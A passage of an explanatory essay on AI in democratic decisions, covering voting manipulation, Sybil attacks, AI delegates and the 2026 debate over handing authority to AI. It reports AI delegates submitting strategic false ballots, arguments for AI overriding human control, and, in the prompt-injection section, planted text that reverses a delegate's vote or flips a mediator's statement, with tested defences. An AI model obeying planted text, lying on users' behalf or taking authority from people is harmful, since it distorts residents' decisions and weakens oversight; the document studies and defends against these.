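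As with an average, a critic who exaggerates may pull the Habermas Machine's text further toward their view, because critiques gave the minority's opinions more weight. The final vote limits this, since the group can reject a revision that goes too far.

Lies can also leave everyone worse off. If all three A-supporters rank B last, the B-supporters can respond by ranking C first, since they prefer C to A. C then wins with 7 points to A's 6, although all five voters prefer B to C. *AI's War on Manipulation* (Faliszewski and Procaccia, 2010) describes an imaginary election with 209 voters in which supporters of the two leading options dishonestly rank each other's favorite low, so an option that only seven people wanted wins.

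### The hope that manipulation is hard to compute

A voter who could gain by lying about their preferences still has to find a ballot that works. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick hoped that the difficulty of finding one could protect elections, but *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election* (1989) first shows that it is easy under the Borda count and several other common rules. A manipulator who knows the other ballots ranks their favorite first, then fills each lower place with any remaining alternative that can go there without overtaking the favorite. If no remaining alternative can go in the next place, no ballot would make the favorite win.

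But this shortcut fails for a rule that chess federations use to break ties. The rule adds up the scores of the opponents each player has beaten, so ranking a favorite higher can raise the scores of the favorite's rivals. Bartholdi and colleagues proved that finding a successful lie under this rule is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

This protection is weak because it applies only to the hardest cases, which require many alternatives. With five alternatives there are only 120 possible rankings, and a computer can try them all almost instantly. In *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?*, Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026) generated 300 five-voter elections in which one voter could gain by lying, and calculated that even a random ballot would succeed 22% of the time. They designed these elections to test language models but have not reported any model's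 results. An AI agent that can run code could pass the test with little strategic insight by checking every ballot.

Walsh (2010), in *Is Computational Complexity a Barrier to Manipulation?*, studied how hard manipulation is in practice and became more doubtful that complexity is a barrier. Proofs also support this doubt. *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (2011) shows that a random lie by a random voter succeeds with non-negligible probability unless the rule is close to a dictatorship or to a choice between two alternatives.

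*The Geometry of Manipulation* (Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel, 2009) proves a related result for four or more alternatives, under rules that treat all alternatives alike, and concludes that computational hardness cannot hide manipulations completely. But the proof guarantees only a tiny probability of manipulation, less than one in 10³⁴ for 20,000 voters and four alternatives. It shows that no such rule makes opportunities to lie exponentially rare, but not that they are common.

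### Knowing how others will vote

Manipulators also need to know roughly how other people will vote. The A-supporter who ranks B last gains only because the race between A and B is close. *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information* (Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit, 2024) tested how much information is enough. The researchers trained over 100,000 neural networks to vote in simulated elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates. Each network received its own voter's preferences and one kind of poll result, such as which candidate would win each pairwise contest. It scored well if its ballot produced a better outcome for its voter than an honest ballot would have.

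| Rule | How it picks a winner | What the networks learned |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | Points by position | Easy to manipulate, even for fairly small networks |
| Instant runoff | Repeatedly removes the candidate with the fewest first places | Hard to manipulate with limited information, though a voter who knew every ballot could gain a lot |
| Nanson | Repeatedly removes candidates with below-average Borda scores | Manipulable in two of the three kinds of simulated election, although the problem is NP-hard |
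| Minimax | Picks the candidate whose worst pairwise defeat is smallest | Among the hardest to manipulate |
| Split Cycle | Ignores the narrowest majority in each cycle and picks whoever is then unbeaten | Among the hardest to manipulate |

In two of the three kinds of simulated election, large enough networks could gain something by manipulating the vote under all eight rules tested, knowing only who would win each pairwise contest. In the third, where voters prefer candidates who are close to them on a two-dimensional map of opinions, even the best networks couldn't gain under Minimax, Nanson or Split Cycle. The Schulze method may also resist manipulation in this third kind of election, because its winners are always among Split Cycle's, but the researchers didn't test it.

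AI can supply this kind of information. A campaign that can predict residents' votes from a small survey, as in the Brazilian experiment, can estimate the results of the pairwise contests without seeing anyone's ballot. Secret ballots and a ban on publishing late polls would therefore protect less against manipulation than they used to.

In a town of 20,000, a single false ballot still almost never matters, which is why Holliday and colleagues studied committees. AI delegates could make false ballots matter by coordinating them. Suppose 12,000 residents rank A>B>C and 8,000 rank B>C>A. B wins the Borda count by 28,000 points to 24,000, but a company whose delegates vote for just over 4,000 of A's supporters could make A win by having those delegates rank B last. No resident would need to know about it. Faliszewski and Procaccia warned in 2010 that software agents have the patience to find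 the best lies and no moral duty to be honest. If both sides used such agents, C could easily win.

### Why a loyal delegate may lie

Telling a delegate the truth doesn't prevent manipulation, because the delegate can still lie on the ballot. By the revelation principle from the section on bargaining, a machine that knows people's true preferences can play their strategies for them and reach the same result. If the mechanism rewards lies, the machine lies for them, as Cora's agent did when it asked for $51.67 although the noise cost her only $40.

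Dube (2026), in *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, calculated how much a person can gain by lying to their own delegate. This gain is the difference between what the delegate achieves after an honest report and the most it could achieve after any report. Honesty is therefore the best policy exactly when the delegate already makes the best move it can for its user. In the five-voter election, an A-supporter can safely tell a loyal delegate their true ranking, A>B>C, and the delegate will submit A>C>B.

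Suppose the town forbids this and requires delegates to submit their users' rankings unchanged. The A-supporter can then simply tell the delegate A>C>B. Dube proved that no restriction on a delegate can do all three of these things:

- change what the delegate does for an honest user, away from that user's best outcome;
- keep honesty the user's best policy;
- leave the user's best outcome reachable through some report.

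Dube gives the example of a bidding agent that may bid at most 40% of the value its user reports, when the best bid is half the true value. The user can get the best bid just by overstating the value by 25%. In a test of language models from five providers with a similar cap, honest users of every model got less than they could have, and overstating the value recovered the loss.

Ballots from loyal delegates are therefore poor evidence of what a town's residents want. Publishing that 4,000 people ranked B last would be misleading if B was their second choice. A strategy-proof rule solves this problem because a delegate can't do better for its resident than to report the resident's preferences honestly. The town could use majority votes for yes-or-no questions and medians for amounts. For choices among several options, a rule such as Minimax at least reduces the benefit of lying. The Clarke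 rule is also strategy-proof, but two delegates can still manipulate it by coordinating their reports.

### Fake participants

Fake participants, also called Sybils, are identities controlled by one actor that a system counts as separate people. They help that actor most under rules that favor many small contributions over one large one. In quadratic voting, one person with ten accounts can buy ten votes for 10 credits instead of 100. In general, *v* votes spread evenly over *k* identities cost *v*²/*k* credits.

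Quadratic funding is even more vulnerable because public money is at stake. The resident whose $100 gift to a statue earned no match could split it evenly among 100 accounts and get the statue $9,900 from the matching fund.

Methods that protect minorities create a similar incentive. On Polis, an attacker with 20 accounts could gain the near-veto that a small cluster holds. If 1,000 real residents help choose a proportional slate of ten statements, an attacker who adds 112 fake residents who all share one opinion controls just over a tenth of the participants and is entitled to a statement. Community Notes is somewhat harder to manipulate because a note needs support from raters who usually disagree, so an attacker would have to build believable accounts on both sides.

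Faking participation was already easy before language models. In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, including 7.7 million that one college student submitted under invented names.

Investigators can often catch fake comment campaigns because the comments repeat the same text or arrive in suspicious bursts. AI-run personas are harder to catch because each can have its own background and writing style, take part in small discussions for months before the vote the attacker wants to influence, and answer an AI interviewer's follow-up questions. An interview that takes a resident an hour would take an attacker very little effort, so the effort of taking part no longer keeps fake participants out.

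The better defense is proof of personhood, meaning any way to show that an account belongs to a real person who has no other account. A town can do this easily by mailing a one-time code to everyone on its electoral roll. This misses residents who aren't registered, and someone could steal the letters, but an attacker abroad can't invent 10,000 voters. A worldwide consultation has no such roll, so it would have to rely on government documents, people vouching for each other, or body measurements such as iris scans.

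All of these put privacy at risk. A database that links people's documents to their political opinions is dangerous if it leaks or if a hostile government takes it over, and people can't change their irises the way they change a password. Cryptography can reduce the risk by letting residents prove that they are on the list and haven't voted yet, without revealing which person on the list they are. But whoever enrolls people still has to check who they are, and people without documents may be left out.

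Proof of personhood also doesn't stop people from renting out their identities. AI delegates would make this easier, because a resident could hand over their login once and let the buyer's agent vote on every question from then on.

AI can distort what people's contributions mean even if every participant is real. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues) describes a public-comment process with strong identity checks in which many people have AI write their comments. Officials often treat a long, well-argued letter as a sign that the writer cares and knows about an issue. When anyone can produce such a letter in seconds, it is no longer evidence of either. A million comments can also overwhelm the agency that has to read them, even if each one is harmless by itself.

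A town can avoid much of this by choosing whom to ask. If it draws 200 residents by lot from the electoral roll, it doesn't matter how many accounts or letters anyone creates. For an open consultation, the town could draw 50 participants at random and ask them to show up in person. If 10% of the accounts were fake, the sample would have a 99.5% chance of including at least one fake account.

### Text planted for an AI system to read

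A language model receives instructions and content as the same kind of input, so a participant can submit text that changes what the system does instead of giving an opinion. Security researchers call this prompt injection. If a resident's comment included an order to ignore all other comments, a human clerk would disregard the order, but a model sometimes follows it.

Hall reports in *I Built Myself an AI Delegate* that hidden text made the delegate reverse its vote, and that the attack took about ten minutes to work out. Newer models often notice such text and object to it, but the delegate's model didn't. Hall also built a system to imitate the proxy adviser ISS. It was harder to sway, but planted text still changed its recommendation on one controversial proposal. Hall expects campaigns to start testing the wording of ballot measures on the major AI models, just as website owners now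 write for search engines. This would be hard to ban because there is no clear line between misleading a model and writing persuasively.

An AI mediator is a more attractive target for manipulation than one person's delegate, because it writes for the whole group. Gudiño-Rosero tested attacks on a mediator using opinions from the Habermas Machine experiments on 62 policy questions. In each test, planted text replaced one participant's opinion, and a classifier checked whether the group statement still took the same side. Groups with evenly balanced opinions were the most vulnerable. When the planted text supported a policy, 79.2% of statements that had been ambiguous switched to supporting it, compared with 58% of those that had opposed it.

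With nearly all the models, planted text that favored the positions of right-wing unionist parties also succeeded more often than text that favored left-wing parties seeking independence from the UK, so the effects of equal numbers of attackers on both sides would not cancel out.

Gudiño-Rosero then added defenses to one small model, Llama 3.1 8B.

| Defenses in use | Statements whose position was wrong after an attack |
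|---|---|
| None | 57.9% |
| A detector that deletes suspicious text | 47.7% |
| Detector, plus opinions converted to a standard format | 41.6% |
| Both, plus training the model to count the opinions before it writes | 20.2% |

The detector caught 99.3% of the planted texts and flagged no genuine opinions, but it reduced the error rate by only about ten percentage points, probably because the model was poor at working out the majority view even without the planted text. That would explain why training it to count helped most. A stronger model might make fewer such mistakes.

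The full set of defenses also changed the position of about 15% of statements when there was no attack. If all those changes were errors, the defenses would do more good than harm only when attackers targeted more than about 28% of consultations. Gudiño-Rosero warns that attackers can study any published detector and learn to avoid it.

A town could get better protection by having residents mark whether they support the bypass and using ordinary software to count the answers. The model would write only the explanation, which anyone could compare with the totals. The Habermas Machine's final vote, which Gudiño-Rosero's test left out, is another safeguard, at least in small groups.

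Attackers can also plant text long before a consultation begins. *AI Manipulation* (Miller, 2026) describes efforts to shape the websites that AI models read, so that the models repeat an attacker's story as if it came from a legitimate source. Research that Miller led at the think tank Demos found that five leading models presented a sanctioned Russian influence operation favorably. A delegate that searches the web for facts about the bypass could pick up false claims in the same way, and a filter on residents' comments wouldn't catch them.

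The town could limit delegates to a fixed set of documents, such as the traffic study and a statement from each side. It could also have each delegate judge several neutral rewordings of the proposal and alert its resident if its vote changes with the wording. Both measures make outside attacks harder, but they give more power to whoever selects the documents and writes the rewordings.

### What an operator can change

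The operator of an AI system can manipulate a collective decision without breaking into the system, because the operator chooses the model, writes its instructions, and often decides which options people see and which rule counts their votes. Computer scientists call this kind of manipulation control. In *How Hard Is It to Control an Election?*, Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1987) showed that some voting rules resist control because it takes too much computation, while others are vulnerable.

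Predicted preferences make control easier. Suppose residents propose ten road plans and the operator has to choose three for the ballot. There are only 120 possible shortlists, so the operator can simulate a vote on each one and publish the shortlist that leads to the result it wants. It could also compare voting rules, since the choice of rule can change the winner. In the five-voter election, the Borda count picks B while most other rules pick A. The votes would still be counted accurately, so nothing in the count would look suspicious. To prevent this, the town should fix the voting rule and the method of choosing the shortlist before anyone collects opinions.

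Instructions to the model are harder to regulate, because small effects can come from wording that seems harmless. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine language models to improve people's social media posts on subjects such as abortion, feminism and climate change while preserving their meaning. They rated how favorable each post was to its subject before and after editing, and found that the edits consistently moved opinions in one direction. For example, one of Google's Gemma models made posts more favorable on every topic except atheism.

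Asking a model for its opinion isn't a reliable test for this bias. The models' stated opinions were only moderately correlated with the direction of their edits, and on atheism their edits went against their stated opinions.

Tsirtsis and colleagues also modeled how such edits spread. In their model, each person repeatedly averages their original opinion with the AI-edited opinions they see from others. Suppose everyone starts at 0.5, gives their original opinion a weight of 20%, and sees posts that the AI has moved a tenth of the way toward 1. A single edit moves an opinion from 0.50 to 0.55. But people then write posts that reflect what they have read, the AI edits those too, and opinion eventually settles at about 0.64, a shift nearly three times as large as one edit would cause.

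This amplification depends on how easily people are influenced. If they give their original opinion a weight of 50%, the total shift is slightly smaller than the shift from a single edit. Real people may also notice the slant and discount it. The measured bias in the edits is therefore stronger evidence than any forecast of its effect on public opinion.

### Audits, published code and competing systems

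The same researchers audited "Explain this post", a feature of the social network X in which the AI model Grok adds context to posts. They gave Grok people's posts about abortion, using the instructions that X had published for the feature. Grok was more likely to add context that agreed with a pro-life post than with a pro-choice one. The researchers traced this difference to a single guideline in the instructions. The effect may well have been accidental, but an operator who wanted it could have produced it the same way.

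Outsiders could find the cause only because X had published the instructions. But publication helps only if somebody checks what was published, and the bug that gave all Polis statements the same weight lasted sixteen months even though the code was public. An operator could also publish one version and run another. The town should therefore require a record of the exact model, instructions and inputs behind each result, so that an auditor can run the system again and compare the results. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also recommend keeping decision records.

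An auditor can test for bias without understanding how the model works, for example by swapping support and opposition in all the residents' comments and running the system again. An unbiased mediator should then write roughly the opposite statement. If it wrote a warm endorsement of the bypass from the real comments but only a cautious rejection from the reversed ones, the town would know that something was wrong. The test wouldn't reveal a biased shortlist or a missing document.

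Competition between AI systems offers limited protection. Tsirtsis and colleagues found similar biases in models from different companies, possibly because the companies train them on much of the same internet data. A resident who switched providers might get the same bias, and agreement among several models could reflect a shared error. Hall adds that if three AI advisers came to control 80% of shareholder votes, companies and activists would learn to persuade those three. Hall wants AI companies to offer models with openly different political leanings, so that users can choose one that suits them.

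People may also concentrate power in one system by choice. Under liquid democracy, voters can give their vote to someone they trust, who can pass it on to someone else. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) warns that a single capable AI agent could collect many people's votes this way. It cites experiments in which people delegated two to three times as often as theory predicted, and the group made worse decisions than it would have by ordinary majority vote. A town could cap the number of votes that any one agent, or any one company's agents, may cast.

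Competing systems are still useful for catching one dishonest operator. The town could let supporters and opponents of the bypass each choose a company to summarize the same comments, and have a clerk read the original comments wherever the two summaries differ. To find biases that both systems share, the clerk would also have to read a random sample of the comments on which the summaries agree.

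## When a decision run by AI has the right to bind people

Suppose the town takes all these precautions, so that its system has an honest operator, real participants and no planted text, and the result is a decision to build the bypass. A resident whose garden the road will cross can still ask why she has to accept it. Telling her that most people are happy with the system doesn't answer her, because they could be happy with one that treats her unfairly. Surveys and experiments measure perceived legitimacy, which is people's belief that a decision has the right to bind them. Whether it actually has that right depends on the reasons they have to accept it.

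### Four grounds for authority

Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, judge AI tools against six democratic values. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, list three common justifications for democracy. Most of these fall under four grounds:

- Equal say: everyone has the same right to contribute to the decision.
- Acceptable reasons: the people who lose can see why they lost, and have a reason to accept the result even though they still disagree with it.
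- Good outcomes: the procedure tends to make better decisions than the alternatives would.
- Contest and replacement: people can challenge a decision and remove those who make it.

A procedure can do well on one ground and badly on another. A coin toss treats everyone equally but doesn't tend to choose well. A wise king may choose well, but his subjects can't remove him.

| Role of the AI | Equal say | Acceptable reasons | Good outcomes | Contest and replacement |
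|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts ballots under a published rule | Yes, if the rule treats voters alike | Yes, anyone can check the count | As good as the voters' judgment | Yes, through a recount |
| Mediates | Yes, if everyone can vote on the text | The vote is a reason, the drafting is not | Better if it brings out new facts | Yes, if people can reject the text |
| Votes as a delegate | On paper, but some delegates may be worse than others | Only if people can check their delegates | Perhaps better informed | Yes, but few users correct their delegates |
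| Decides alone | No, unless people set its aims | Hard to provide | Strong where people agree on the aim | Only if someone can overrule it |

An AI system that sorts written comments is harder to justify than one that counts ballots, because nobody can check its themes with a recount. Weinberg imagines a state that receives 15,000 responses on healthcare in English, Spanish and Mandarin. The AI's summary puts the Spanish speakers' worries about care for undocumented residents under "access and affordability", and presents a split over rural clinics and urban hospitals as broad agreement. Neither the participants nor the organizers can easily detect these errors. Weinberg proposes showing people how the system categorized their own comments and letting them report mistakes, which would give them some power to contest the result.

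### The case against AI in formal decisions

Lazar and Manuali argue that democracy's main purpose is to let people with conflicting interests live together, so its procedures must be fair, simple, secure, transparent and open to challenge. Majority voting meets these requirements. Someone who watched the count and lost has a strong reason to accept the result, although the reason is weaker for a minority that always loses. If a language model turns everyone's opinions into a verdict, nobody can show the losers how it did so or guarantee that nothing else influenced the verdict. A different random seed (the number that starts the model's random choices) might have produced a different verdict.

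The town could publish the model and fix the random seed so that anyone could reproduce the verdict. But the resident still wouldn't know why this model and this seed should determine what happens to her garden.

Lazar and Manuali would also object to an AI delegate that predicted its user perfectly. It works from the preferences its user already has, so the user never changes their mind after meeting someone who disagrees. Lazar and Manuali value such meetings for their own sake, and because people who argue in public bring out hidden information and sometimes propose something new. They concede that politicians often represent voters badly, that AI agents might be more faithful, and that the experiment is worth running.

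Some of their evidence is dated, because it comes from models from 2024 and earlier that missed details scattered through long documents. Newer models may do better. Their main argument doesn't depend on such errors, since even an accurate verdict needs a reason that the losers can check.

Still, the argument is much stronger against letting AI decide than against letting it draft, so it doesn't fully support their conclusion that language models should stay out of formal decision-making altogether. If an AI mediator drafts a text and residents then vote on it, the losers have the same reason to accept the result as in any other vote. They can't see exactly how the text was written, but the same is true when a committee drafts it in private.

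Revel and Pénigaud also oppose binding uses, because they deny that people have a collective will before some procedure forms it. If they are right, a system's authority has to come from the way people took part, not from how accurately it predicts their opinions. They warn against using such tools to justify political outcomes after the fact. For example, a council that had already chosen the bypass could rerun a consultation with different instructions until the summary supported that choice.

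### The case for wider automation

Defenders of binding AI decisions can draw a strong argument from the philosopher Joseph Raz's theory of authority, which was not written about AI. Raz held that an authority is normally legitimate for people if they do better at what they already have reason to do by following it than by relying on their own judgment. A dispatcher, for example, has reason to save as many patients as possible. If an AI system's ambulance assignments save more patients than the dispatcher's own would, overriding the system out of pride leads to avoidable deaths.

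Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, describes AI developers who make a similar argument. If AI has proved better than people at curing diseases and averting disasters, they say, it would be unreasonable, and perhaps wrong, for people to insist on staying in control. They compare this to self-driving cars, saying that people should drive much less if statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers.

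One reply is that knowing better doesn't give anyone the right to decide for others. The philosopher David Estlund called the assumption that it does the expert/boss fallacy. For example, a guest who knows more about nutrition than the host has no right to reorganize the host's kitchen. Raz also made an exception for matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly.

Judging whether AI makes better decisions also requires a measure of "better". Nearly everyone wants fewer deaths on the road, so crash statistics can show that a machine drives better. No statistic can show that saving a commuter ten minutes is worth an hour of noise for someone living beside the route. A system designed to find the best plan would already rely on somebody's judgment about how to weigh the two. Good outcomes can therefore justify letting AI decide how to pursue goals people have agreed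 on, but not letting it choose the goals.

### What makes losers accept a decision

Political scientists call the losing side's acceptance that a decision is legitimate "losers' consent." Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, tested whether AI could strengthen it. They recruited 181 US residents with work experience through Prolific, a website for paid study participants. About half first talked about their lives and opinions with an AI voice interviewer for 45 minutes. A week later, everyone voted on three proposals: a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour, the use of race and gender in hiring, and a strong preference for domestic hiring.

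About half of each group then saw a map that placed other participants by how strongly a model predicted they would support the proposal. Those who saw the map had to look at three people with different views, and could read and hear parts of those people's interviews. Finally, everyone saw a decision that went against their own position.

| Outcome | Effect of the map | Effect of the interview |
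|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the decision | +0.77 | No clear effect |
| Trust in the process | +0.71 | No clear effect |
| Willingness to comply | +0.34 (p = 0.06) | No clear effect |
| Feeling heard | +0.29 (p = 0.06) | +0.51 |

The effects are in standard deviations. If trust follows a bell curve, an effect of 0.71 means that the average person who saw the map trusted the process more than about 76% of those who didn't. The map increased trust in the process but had no clear effect on support for the policies.

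These figures apply to people who had only the map or only the interview. Among people who had also been interviewed, the map raised trust by only about 0.18 (0.71 minus an interaction of 0.53). Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people felt more invested and so reacted worse to losing. So a town that interviewed its residents and then showed them the map might gain much less trust than the headline result implies.

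To make everyone lose, the researchers chose which people appeared on each map so that the average predicted support matched the announced decision. Supporters of the $30 wage saw a crowd that mostly opposed it, and opponents saw a crowd that mostly supported it. This is a reasonable way to study losing, but it means that a selected crowd and an invented result increased trust. Some participants correctly suspected that the percentages weren't real, and one said that hearing their own recording, which was genuine, had reassured them. A council that wanted the bypass could use the same display to win consent for a rigged decision.

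In follow-up interviews with 22 participants, one objected that majority support was not in itself a reason and wanted to know whether the policy would be good for business. Others wanted a way to revise proposals or vote again. Participants generally accepted AI for collecting and summarizing views but not for making the final decision, especially when the stakes were high.

### What surveys of public attitudes can show

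In a Collective Intelligence Project survey of 1,103 people in 69 countries about AI in democratic life, 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions for them than elected representatives. In the project's 2025 dialogues, 58% had said this about their local representatives, but the questions were worded differently, so it is risky to infer a trend.

Far fewer people wanted AI to take over. When asked how they would most like their community to make decisions, 3.7% chose an AI that decides for them, 8.4% chose a human who does so, and 49.7% chose an AI that helps them understand the issues while they decide. These answers are consistent with the 36.6%, since people can have a low opinion of politicians and still want to decide for themselves.

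Even when the survey asked people to assume that AI decides more accurately than humans, 65.8% said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under, and 70.6% said it should never set a criminal sentence. Respondents widely agreed that humans should decide because they are the ones affected, a reason that greater accuracy does not address.

Support for AI delegates depended on the task. While 26.6% would let an AI represent their arguments, only 9.5% would be comfortable with one attending a meeting in their place. 77.2% said they would be more likely to take part in a decision if an AI sent them a personal report on how it would affect their household, but people often overestimate how much they will do. Nearly half also said a main reason they don't take part is that their view wouldn't change anything, and a report can't fix that.

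The Collective Intelligence Project says that the survey is not a nationally representative poll. The participants came from Prolific, 67% of them were under 35, and most were urban and comfortable online. An average of 16 people per country is also too few to compare countries. More participants of the same kind wouldn't make the survey representative, because people who avoid the internet or distrust AI would still be missing.

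In the German survey that Sharoff describes, AI skeptics were especially reluctant to join, which suggests that it matters who takes part. Similarly, everyone in the losers' consent experiment had agreed to share audio recordings online, so its results may not apply to residents who would refuse.

None of these studies could show that a decision has the right to bind people, even with a perfect sample. If 90% of the town said they would accept an AI decider, that would be a good reason to put the question to a vote, but it would not count as consent from the other 10%.

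### From advice to binding power

Ovadya and colleagues classify public processes by how much power an authority has given them. They designed their scale, the Democracy Levels, mainly for AI companies and regulators, but it also works for a town's decision about tolls.

| Level | What the public process does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The council sets the toll |
| 1 | Informs the authority | Residents advise, and the council interprets the advice |
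| 2 | Specifies a complete decision | The residents' toll applies unless the council vetoes it under rules fixed in advance |
| 3 | Binds the authority | The residents' toll applies if it is legal and feasible |
| 4 | Starts automatically | A new binding process begins whenever traffic grows by 10% |
| 5 | Governs itself | Residents also decide when and how such processes run |

Most of the well-known experiments are at level 1. Ovadya and colleagues put Collective Constitutional AI there because Anthropic decided afterwards what to do with the public's principles. The project could have reached level 2 if Anthropic had set rules in advance for editing and rejecting the principles, and level 3 if it had promised to adopt the result.

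Engaged California, a state government program, uses AI to organize residents' contributions. Its first topic was rebuilding after the 2025 Los Angeles fires. Weinberg says the program's thematic summaries inform officials but mentions no promise to act on them, so this program would also be at level 1.

In Japan, the party Team Mirai has brought such a process into parliament. The engineer and novelist Takahiro Anno founded the party in 2025, and it won one seat in the upper house that July and eleven of the 465 in the lower house in February 2026. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation* describes how the process works. A citizen tells a chatbot about a problem, the chatbot asks follow-up questions and drafts a proposal, and the citizen confirms that the summary matches their experience. If enough people back the idea, it becomes an official proposal that the party's lawmakers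 might submit. Many of the party's bills are small and uncontroversial, such as offering HPV vaccination to men. On divisive questions, the party holds a direct vote instead of taking a position, and it doesn't act without consensus.

Team Mirai is still at level 1, perhaps on the way to level 2. The article says that the party turns conversations with AI into law, but it also uses the words "might submit", so the lawmakers still choose whether to submit anything. Even if the party bound itself completely, it would need votes from many members outside the party to pass a law, which limits the damage a bad summary could do.

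Three systems from earlier sections are binding: Aarau's budget vote, Community Notes and the allocation of donated kidneys. In all three, a fixed formula that outsiders can read, not a language model, determines the final result, and people supply the judgments or set the weights.

A high level isn't enough on its own. Meta's Oversight Board regularly makes binding rulings on individual posts, which Ovadya and colleagues count as level 4, but it wasn't designed to represent the public. They therefore assess the quality of a process separately, including whether its participants are representative and informed, whether it can withstand manipulation, and whether outsiders can understand it. They warn that moving up a level too soon can bind an authority to a bad decision.

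Another limitation of the levels is that they measure how much power moves from an authority to a public process, but not how much moves from people to machines within that process. An assembly of 20,000 AI delegates could formally reach level 5 even if nobody supervised it. A higher level also isn't always more legitimate for a town, because voters can remove an elected council but not a panel of 200 residents drawn by lot.

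### The November 2026 dispute

On November 25, 2026, Mills reported in Axios that executives at other companies were pushing back against a common view inside Anthropic, that humanity should give some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Anonymous sources familiar with internal discussions said some employees believed that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand over authority safely instead of fighting to keep it. Mills also cited a February interview in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. Amodei had also said there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they decide worse.

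Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Neither named Anthropic.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports his view that neither efficiency nor security would justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination. He opposed AI that governs, but distinguished it from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a drug. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he thought automating more tasks was clearly desirable in many cases, but would consider limits to protect jobs or to stop AI from building more powerful AI too autonomously.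 He accused rivals of "vibes-based" positioning, meaning they repeated slogans about human control without changing their products.

Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times noted that Amodei's post didn't address his earlier remarks (*Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, 2026). Williams argued that it was reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders (*Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, 2026).

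Part of the confusion comes from mixing up expecting a handover with wanting one. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls the expectation a "silent consensus" in the industry. He says people share it because they think a handover is inevitable, not because they think it would be good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes an employee of a large AI lab who said that rule by AI was not his preferred outcome, but that he saw no other option once superintelligence arrived.

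The chief executives have stated similar positions. Altman called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea", and Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, reports that Amodei used the same phrase about handing over governance. Their statements leave open where a task ends and governing begins. Allocating a kidney looks like a life-critical task, but deciding how many points a patient should earn for a year of waiting is governing. A company could sincerely oppose AI government and still sell a system that makes such choices as part of a task.

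### Who can change the mechanism or switch it off

In practice, the supplier of such a system can often change it. Weinberg points out that a few private companies control most of the infrastructure for AI-assisted deliberation and can change its terms or behavior, or discontinue it, without asking anyone. A model update could change how the town makes decisions without any vote. International monitoring norms exist for election technology, but Weinberg finds no established standard or certification for AI deliberation tools. The town's contract should therefore fix the model version and require the council's approval for any change.

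Residents also need a way to end the arrangement without going through the system itself. If AI delegates voted on whether to keep AI delegates, residents who never check theirs would in effect vote for the model's default. Residents should cast these votes in person or by post, and clerks should count them by hand.

An expiry date would help. Ovadya and colleagues mention binding powers that last for two years. If such powers lapsed unless residents renewed them, a system that residents neglected would end rather than continue by default. The town might lose a useful system through low turnout, but it could vote to bring it back.

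Switching the system off should affect only future decisions, or the losers would try to reopen every result. Residents still need to be able to appeal to a person who can overturn a decision, for example if the model missed a well on the route. Since a majority would control the switch, it wouldn't protect a minority that keeps losing. That minority needs rights that a court can enforce against the town, whatever system the town uses.

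A legal right to switch the system off is also of little use if nobody can manage without it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and states have served human interests partly because they needed people to take part. As AI replaces people's work and judgment, they expect voting and other controls to weaken, even if no AI system tries to seize power. In the town, this could happen unnoticed as clerks who knew how to read 4,000 letters retire and nobody replaces them. The council could guard against it by making one substantial decision a year without the system, with staff and residents doing all the work.
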